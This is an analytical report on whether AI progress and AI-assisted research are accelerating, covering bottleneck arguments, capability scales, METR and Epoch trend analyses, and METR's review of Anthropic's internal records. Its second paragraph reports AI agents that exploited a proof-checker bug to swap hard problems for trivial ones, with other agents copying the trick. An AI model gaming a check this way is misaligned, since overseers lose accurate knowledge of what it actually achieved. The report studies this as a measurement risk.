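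Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software, mathematics and games have answers that a computer can check, while many practical skills depend on data that laboratories can't easily generate. This division could end if a system built to optimise algorithms discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

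The narrow loop also needs a reliable measure of success. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall or degenerate if tests don't improve as fast as the systems they measure. They describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. If a laboratory's loop optimised a similarly flawed test, scores would accelerate even though the models' abilities did not.

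### Lambert's argument from friction

Nathan Lambert's case for "lossy self-improvement", in Interconnects, combines several of these limits. One source of friction is that a model can score well without being useful. Agents are good at lowering a single measure of error, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage after pretraining, he says more than 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other skills.

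Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions and people have to direct the agents. A researcher can manage three or four agents well, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about work that can't be split among processors. If 10% of a project has to happen in sequence, 10 agents can make it 5.3 times as fast and 100 agents 9.2 times, and no number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast. The arithmetic is the same as in the growth spurt model.

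Competition within companies for money and chips also slows progress, though by less. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen used the term "complexity brake" for the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, and this effect underlies all of these bottlenecks.

Lambert expects roughly linear progress, but friction produces this only if the losses it causes increase as models improve. If friction absorbs half of a 20% gain in every generation, each generation still gains 10%, and growth remains exponential. Lambert gives reasons to expect rising losses, since both complexity and the number of agents keep growing, but he doesn't measure how fast the losses rise. His argument also relies on people remaining the source of research judgement, which could change.

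### Working on the bottleneck itself

When one part of AI research becomes the main constraint, improving it becomes more valuable, and a laboratory can move its agents there from parts that are already efficient. Genewein and colleagues list possible remedies for each bottleneck they consider. For example, more capable systems could design better experiments and so run fewer of them, or help create tests for their successors.

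AI labour can also expand much faster than human labour. The chip industry took about 45 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a laboratory could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other uses, or within weeks by installing new ones. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase in AI labour would take about 15 months at constant cost. They add that this applies only to the thinking part of research, so a shortage of experiments could still hold research back.

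The share of work that needs people isn't fixed either. In Tadepalli's baseline estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. If 10% of a project needed people, one doubling would reduce that to 4% and raise the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law from 10-fold to 25-fold. This assumes that tasks are hard for AI because they are long. If the remaining tasks are hard because they require taste or judgement, longer time horizons may not help as much.

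No single bottleneck has overwhelming evidence behind it. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the ones they list would halt progress for years or only slow it down. But even if each bottleneck is unlikely to end an acceleration, together they could be likely to, because a lasting acceleration has to get past all of them. For example, if five independent bottlenecks each had a 20% chance of ending an acceleration, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would do so.

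The amount of progress made before a bottleneck takes effect matters as much as whether the bottleneck exists. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible, but they accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. They don't know how far AI could advance before then. A limit that takes effect after a twofold gain in efficiency would allow only a brief acceleration, while one that takes effect after a thousandfold gain would come too late to prevent an explosion.

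## How the choice of capability score decides whether a trend looks straight

To find out whether AI progress has accelerated, researchers have to plot a score over time, and the shape of the plot depends on the score they choose. In chess, for example, the standard rating, Elo, is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure, in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. The table, which leaves out draws, tracks a chess program that gains 100 points a year on an opponent that never improves.

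| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The lead grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially and the share of games won flattens out, although all three columns describe the same games. Some papers contrast chess with other fields because chess programs improve only linearly, but Ord points out that the improvement could equally be called exponential.

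A percentage growth rate makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as playing strength, where a player at zero would never win. Elo ratings have no true zero, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predicted results unchanged. But it would turn a 10% rise, from 1,000 to 1,100, into a 5% rise, from 2,000 to 2,100. On a logarithmic scale such as Elo, a constant rate therefore means gaining the same number of points each year.

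Chess also has the advantage that being good at it is almost the same as winning. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no general score for AI has this advantage. If one person answers six of ten questions correctly on a maths test and another answers four, nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better at maths.

### What one ECI point means

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. The equation is

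score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so the ECI is a logarithmic scale of odds, much like Elo. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to all the results at once, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

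The size of a point is a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. It would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the grounds that its score is 15% higher.

It is less clear whether equal gains in points represent equal amounts of progress. Under the equation, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 73%, and every benchmark is assumed to have a curve of the same shape. Other S-shaped curves can also fit the results, and would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Lewis thinks the choice of curve would change the details of the ECI's history more than its broad shape.

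He worries more about the benchmarks themselves. People design new tests to separate the best current models, so the tests change along with the models. If AI progress slowed while new tests separated models ever more sharply, scores could keep rising at the old pace. Item response theory can correct for this, but only by assuming that all the curves have the same shape. The data are also thin, with about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and most models have scores on only a minority of them.

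### Time horizons and perfect reliability

METR estimates time horizons with almost the same equation, but it measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time the task takes people. As a result, if successive models complete steadily more of the tasks, the time horizon grows exponentially. Lewis finds that in METR's data, each additional 6% of tasks completed roughly doubles the time horizon.

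Lewis gives an example of what follows from treating the horizon itself as the amount of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. By that measure, this one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the trend is exponential because the time a person needs rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He accepts that this is partly a matter of interpretation. People pay for work by the hour, so doubling the horizon may still double something they value.

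Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't always equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This has only a small effect on METR's logarithmic plot, which almost matches Nguyen and Fithian's plot of each system's estimated ability before conversion into minutes. But they see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks.

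A time horizon can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of making a mistake that ruins the task in each hour of work, and developers reduce this chance by two percentage points a year. The chance would eventually reach zero, and the time horizon would then be infinite.

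| Year | Chance of a ruinous mistake per hour | Time horizon | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6 hours | |
| 1 | 8% | 8.3 hours | 1.26-fold |
| 2 | 6% | 11.2 hours | 1.35-fold |
| 3 | 4% | 17.0 hours | 1.52-fold |
| 4 | 2% | 34.3 hours | 2.02-fold |
| 5 | 0% | Infinite | |

The error rate falls in a straight line, while the horizon grows super-exponentially and reaches infinity after five years. The system then does this kind of task with perfect reliability, but it could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Physicists call an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure a "coordinate singularity".

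In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives a related reason why many people expect time horizons to grow faster. Once AI can plan and correct errors well enough to do tasks that take several weeks, the same skills may let it do tasks that take several months. The plot would then bend upwards even if AI research went no faster. One reader objected that junior software developers who can handle a task of several weeks aren't necessarily ready to lead a project of several years.

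### What survives a change of scale

Ord shows that if a quantity reaches infinity by some date, its logarithm does too. A claim that growth reaches infinity in finite time therefore doesn't depend on whether researchers use a score or its logarithm, but a claim that growth is faster than exponential does.

| Growth of A over time t | Growth of log A |
|---|---|
| Exponential: e^t | Linear: t |
| Super-exponential: e^(t²) | Slower than exponential: t² |
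| Double exponential: e^(e^t) | Exponential: e^t |
| Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 | −log(1 − t), also infinite at t = 1 |

The result covers any two measures where unlimited growth in one implies unlimited growth in the other. It doesn't cover measures with a maximum, which is why the time horizon in the earlier example could become infinite while reliability reached 100%.

Researchers can't use data to test the claim that survives a change of scale, that capability will become infinite at a finite date, because it depends on all future growth. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted METR's results with a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the estimated date stayed close to the date assumed in the calculation. Researchers can test whether recent growth has sped up, but the answer depends on the scale.

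### The scale that matters for self-improvement

A capability score matters for recursive self-improvement to the extent that higher-scoring models do more or better AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) brings more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI again.

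The units of the ECI cancel out in such a loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each ECI point takes about 15% more effective compute and has to raise research effort by about as much. If Epoch AI made its points half as large, both figures would fall to about 7%, and a laboratory that met the condition before would still meet it. Stretching one part of the scale would make no difference either, because the condition compares the effective compute a step takes with the research effort the same step adds.

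Effective compute and research output are better scales for RSI than the ECI, because they are the quantities that remain when the ECI cancels out. They also have a true zero and meaningful multiples. Doubling effective compute is worth as much to a laboratory as doubling the computing power it uses for training, and doubling research output lets it do two months of research in one.

On this scale, the ECI's straight-line rise of about 14 points a year is exponential growth in effective compute. If each point takes 15% more effective compute, the total grows about sevenfold a year, somewhat less than Genewein and colleagues' rough estimate of tenfold. They add that such growth could bring linear gains in what AI can do, exponential gains or something in between. The gains would be linear if each new ability took a fixed multiple of the effective compute needed for the one before.

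Effective compute has weaknesses too. Its measured growth depends on which older model researchers choose for comparison, and Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make today's kinds of models good at work whose quality no algorithm can rate. Some benchmark gains also come from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. This uses more computing power every time the model works, so the same chips can run fewer AI researchers. A laboratory's ECI scores could then accelerate while its research output grew more slowly.

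### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. A straight line on any of these means a constant rate, measured in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so an upward bend means acceleration in the stricter sense.

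Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for all others
- a line with at most one bend, placed wherever it fits best
- five smooth curves that keep getting steeper, the most extreme of which reaches infinity at a finite date

A more flexible curve can fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest models only, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, and measured the error. Then it added one more observation and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first round used models released up to June 2024. To check whether leaving out some of the data would change which curve predicted best, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with different selections of models,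 including one designed so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

A single straight line was not the best predictor on three of the four measures. Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. However, several of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't settle whether it is still speeding up.

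On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark may not reward recent advances, because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and laboratories haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a bend. A straight trend can still be fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into human working time and finds a doubling every 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. The horizon rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

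The three measures that sped up all focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

Lewis's more basic objection is that the three may share a measurement error. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, and many test the kind of step-by-step work that reasoning models do well. METR's tasks change in a similar way as they get longer. The shortest are single actions, while longer ones require many actions in a row, so a small improvement in each action makes a large difference to the result. Steady progress could then appear to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and the time-horizon trend does steepen at about that point. WeirdML, a single benchmark without such a change, shows no steepening.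 Lewis calls the evidence for his explanation far from conclusive. If he is right, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

### METR's doubling times

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 to date. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using more tasks. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

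| Estimate from METR | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026, updated tasks | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The drop in estimated doubling time from seven months to about four and then 3.6 clearly shows faster growth than in 2019–2023, but it gives little sign of a further speed-up during 2026. METR calculated all three January figures from nearly the same data, and choosing a later starting year is enough to cut the doubling time by more than half. The November estimate, about 110 days, is longer than January's estimate for models since 2024 and lies within the 95% confidence interval for models since 2023 (107 to 161 days).

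The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days in the old version of METR's test to 131 in the new one, even though most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

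For the same reason, it would be a mistake to join results from different versions of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and the best public models reached 27 hours in November, but the November figure comes from new and harder tasks. Joining the two would give one doubling in nearly eight months, which would look like a sharp slowdown.

Some errors affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is twice as long as METR estimated, the whole line moves up without getting steeper. The slope would be wrong if the error changed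 with task length, for example because METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

These doubling times describe tasks with checkable answers. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like writing code that passes a test, so research output may be growing more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

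### One bend or continuing acceleration

A trend that bends once and then follows a steeper straight line accelerated at the bend and has grown at a constant rate since. A feedback loop strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself would keep raising the growth rate, whereas a new method might raise it once and lose its effect when researchers have used up the gains. Epoch AI lists several changes that arrived at about the same time as the 2024 bend, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Davidson attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for the same research effort.

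The timing makes AI research labour an unlikely cause of that bend. As late as February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. There may have been another kind of feedback, since Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that reasoning models already help produce training data for their successors. This would count as RSI under the loosest definition, even if people did all the research.

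A single bend can also make published doubling times shrink for years if each report averages over the whole trend. Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months for five years and every four months after that. The average doubling time since the beginning is 6.2 months one year after the bend, 5.8 months after two years and 5.5 months after three.

To look for continuing acceleration, researchers need to examine the period after the bend by itself. Moss comes close by using METR data that begin around the time of the bend. A straight line on the logarithmic scale, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, fits about as well as two curves that can steepen and one that levels off. They differ mainly in their forecasts. The straight line reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, while one of the steepening curves reaches it in November 2027 and the levelling-off curve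 almost never reaches it.

With so few models, changing the break date can even reverse the result. The table is based on four of the WeirdML horizons, and each doubling time comes from the first and last model in that period.

| Break placed at | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024, 1.9 hours) | 5.3 months | 4.6 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024, 6.2 hours) | 3.8 months | 6.5 months |

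Moving the break in the trend by three months turns a slight acceleration into a marked slowdown. The cause is o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which scored far above the earlier trend. Its jump counts as earlier progress if researchers end the old period with it, or as later progress if they place the break just before it. Epoch AI partly avoids this problem by letting reasoning models start from a higher level as well as improve at a different rate.

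METR's January trend has the same weakness, since it uses only 14 models, 11 of which set a record. METR (2026) also puts the usual error in the horizons themselves at a factor of about two in each direction, and says it grows as models complete most of the available tasks. When few tasks are still hard enough for a model to fail, each one has a large effect on its horizon. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models of 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

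A single impressive model is even weaker evidence. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on the ECI, but it was ahead of trend on Anthropic's own index. Todd lists four possible explanations for the jump: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and faster research with AI's help. He finds the first two most plausible. A jump of that kind brings forward progress that would have come later, so the next few models are a better test than Mythos.

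A real acceleration may take a long time to detect. Suppose one time horizon doubles every four months, while another starts at the same pace but each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. After a year, they have grown 8-fold and about 10-fold, a difference well within METR's usual error. After two years, they have grown 64-fold and about 415-fold, an obvious difference. But if both started at 27 hours, even the slower one would by then have reached about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. METR's January tests had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

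## What Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured inside their own laboratories

In the autumn of 2026, two studies of leading laboratories' internal records reached opposite conclusions about whether AI progress had accelerated. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind studied its own records and found no significant acceleration. Internal records cover models that a laboratory never released, as well as staff numbers and computing power, which outsiders usually have to estimate. But even these records contain few models, so much of the dispute is about how to fit a trend to so few.

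### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team used only records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

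The main measure METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) gives the new trend in METR's graph as 29 points a year, which implies that the old trend was about 15 points a year.

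The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Suppose two successive models each solve ten more tasks than the model before. Their gains are equal if the second ten tasks are about as hard to reach as the first, but if the second ten are much harder, the later gain is larger and the trend bends upwards. When METR tried other assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made only 13 months of progress in a year.

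The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, which did not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including their models could distort the comparison.

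Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025. If its normal rate was 18 points a year instead of 15, the new rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. The company's best models now solve most of the tasks in many of its benchmarks, so the scores increasingly depend on the few hard tasks that remain.

METR based its overall conclusion on more evidence than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. The team said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It also saw estimates of algorithmic progress and other intermediate measures that Anthropic did not allow it to publish.

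### A jump at Mythos or a steeper trend

Anthropic had already reported in April 2026, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, that its models' scores on the same index had begun to rise faster. It measured the change as a slope ratio, the slope of the recent trend divided by that of the earlier one. By the company's figures, its eight best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 followed a line that rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at the old rate.

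With one model so far above the line, the slope ratio depends heavily on where the new period begins. Suppose it begins t years before Mythos Preview, with a model exactly on the old line. The ratio is then

slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 · t)

| Start of the new period | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months before Mythos Preview | 3.6 |
| 4 months before | 2.3 |
| 6 months before | 1.9 |
| 12 months before | 1.4 |

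The same jump can thus look like a modest acceleration or a very large one. Anthropic attributed it to "specific human research advances" made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time, according to a passage quoted by the Hacker News user andsoitis. Mythos Preview also belonged to a new class of models, larger than the Opus class. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only 1 point above the old line, within the usual error. If all of Anthropic's research had sped up, the Opus models should eventually have improved too, but Opus 4.7 came out too soon for any help from Mythos to have had much effect.

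By October, METR had scores for several later models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump in progress at Mythos, with the old pace otherwise unchanged, but that this explanation doesn't fit once the internal models are included. The newest models also raised the estimated slope ratio to METR's 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card for a Haiku model.

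A jump could still account for part of the rise. dprkay finds that METR's data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Because a jump doesn't repeat, progress would then continue at about 25 points a year instead of 29, assuming the old trend was about 15. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models share their dates with public models, and takes each pair to be two versions of one model. If so, the graph has fewer independent points than it seems to.

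In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of LessWrong posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the steeper trend. OpenAI's scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each laboratory sped up once, and the best scores in the industry did not speed up twice, to four times the original pace. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

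METR partly agrees, saying that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about why progress was still fast a year later. Continued fast progress is weak evidence on its own that AI was helping, because the faster trend that began with OpenAI's reasoning models also lasted, and coding agents were too weak to explain that trend when it began. To show that AI was sustaining Anthropic's pace, METR needed evidence about how the company's research worked, and most of that evidence is redacted.

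### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, meaning 80% of the extra speed, not of all progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's findings. The table shows how much this result changes with other values from METR's range and with a smaller share for AI.

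| Overall speed compared with before | Speed from AI alone, if AI explains 50% of the increase | If AI explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.20 times | 1.32 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 2.9 times | 1.95 times | 2.52 times |

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the question. One researcher told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had made it practical to test many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. If hiring was the main cause, progress would have accelerated even without feedback from AI.

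METR is more confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic got better models sooner by paying for larger training runs. More computing power for experiments could still explain part of the speedup, and Tadepalli thinks it could reduce AI's share to less than half.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's effect therefore came from helping people work faster.

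### Code volume and self-reported uplift

Anthropic publishes figures on how AI helps its staff, covering how much code they produce and how much faster they feel they work. Both have risen much more than the AECI trend. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in the code its engineers merge each day "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have no direct reason to inflate the total.

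Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up model development by much less. Kwa calculated that it would give researchers an uplift of about 2.8 and make research 1.8 times as productive.

Better results on coding tests also don't show how long a laboratory takes to produce its next model. Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. These results are good evidence that the models became much better at work that AI laboratories need, but faster training code shortens only the part of the work that was waiting for that code to run.

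Self-reports are harder to interpret. The average uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about 4 in April to about 12 in October, but Brinsa reports that the October figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Because the two surveys used different methods, the apparent tripling is also uncertain.

Commenting on the April figure, Redwood Research asked to what extent a fourfold uplift was Anthropic's institutional view, since the company had called it "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". Redwood considered a true fourfold speed-up of all staff work very unlikely.

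Anthropic used an earlier survey in its February 2026 risk report to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

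People also struggle to separate speed from value. An engineer who uses AI to build three internal tools in the time one used to take has tripled her output. But if she would never have bothered to build two of them without AI, the company has gained less than three times the value. METR's survey of technical workers therefore asked about speed and value separately.

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems, but they have become harder to run. When METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial with software developers, more of them refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR also couldn't reliably measure how long people worked when they ran several agents at once.

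### Anthropic's threshold of twice the earlier rate

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

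Anthropic could meet both conditions even if AI alone hasn't doubled the rate of progress. For example, if overall progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the rate only 1.8-fold. The company could also meet the conditions before the doubling happens, since an expected doubling is enough.

METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, which makes the threshold harder to reach. If Anthropic had once sustained a rate 20% above METR's average, progress at 1.9 times that average would be only about 1.6 times the policy's baseline.

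In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

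METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore differ mainly over how to describe an estimate of 1.97 when the threshold is 2. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish the two values.

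In early November, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

### Redacted evidence and commercial incentives

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what the evidence was. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Without that evidence, readers can't check the 80% figure or METR's view, reported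 by Lorica, that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year.

METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that is "hard to say exactly". He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster. That argument is reasonable for training methods but less convincing for broad totals, such as AI's share of research work, which would reveal little about how to build a model.

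Another criticism is that Anthropic may have had a financial reason to report acceleration, since a company that seems to have self-accelerating technology may attract investors. Tom's Hardware objected that the figures in Anthropic's June essay were unaudited and that the company had filed to go public only days earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic also invited METR in while it was preparing its share offering. During METR's visit, chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, so the company was warning about the acceleration as well as reporting it.

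Anthropic told the public that the factor was below 2, although the private estimate was higher. This difference between the two August reports doesn't fit the idea that Anthropic exaggerates for investors. It suggests an incentive to understate, since a company may prefer not to announce that it has reached its own warning threshold. Outsiders can't tell which incentive is stronger, and either one is a reason to want the underlying figures.

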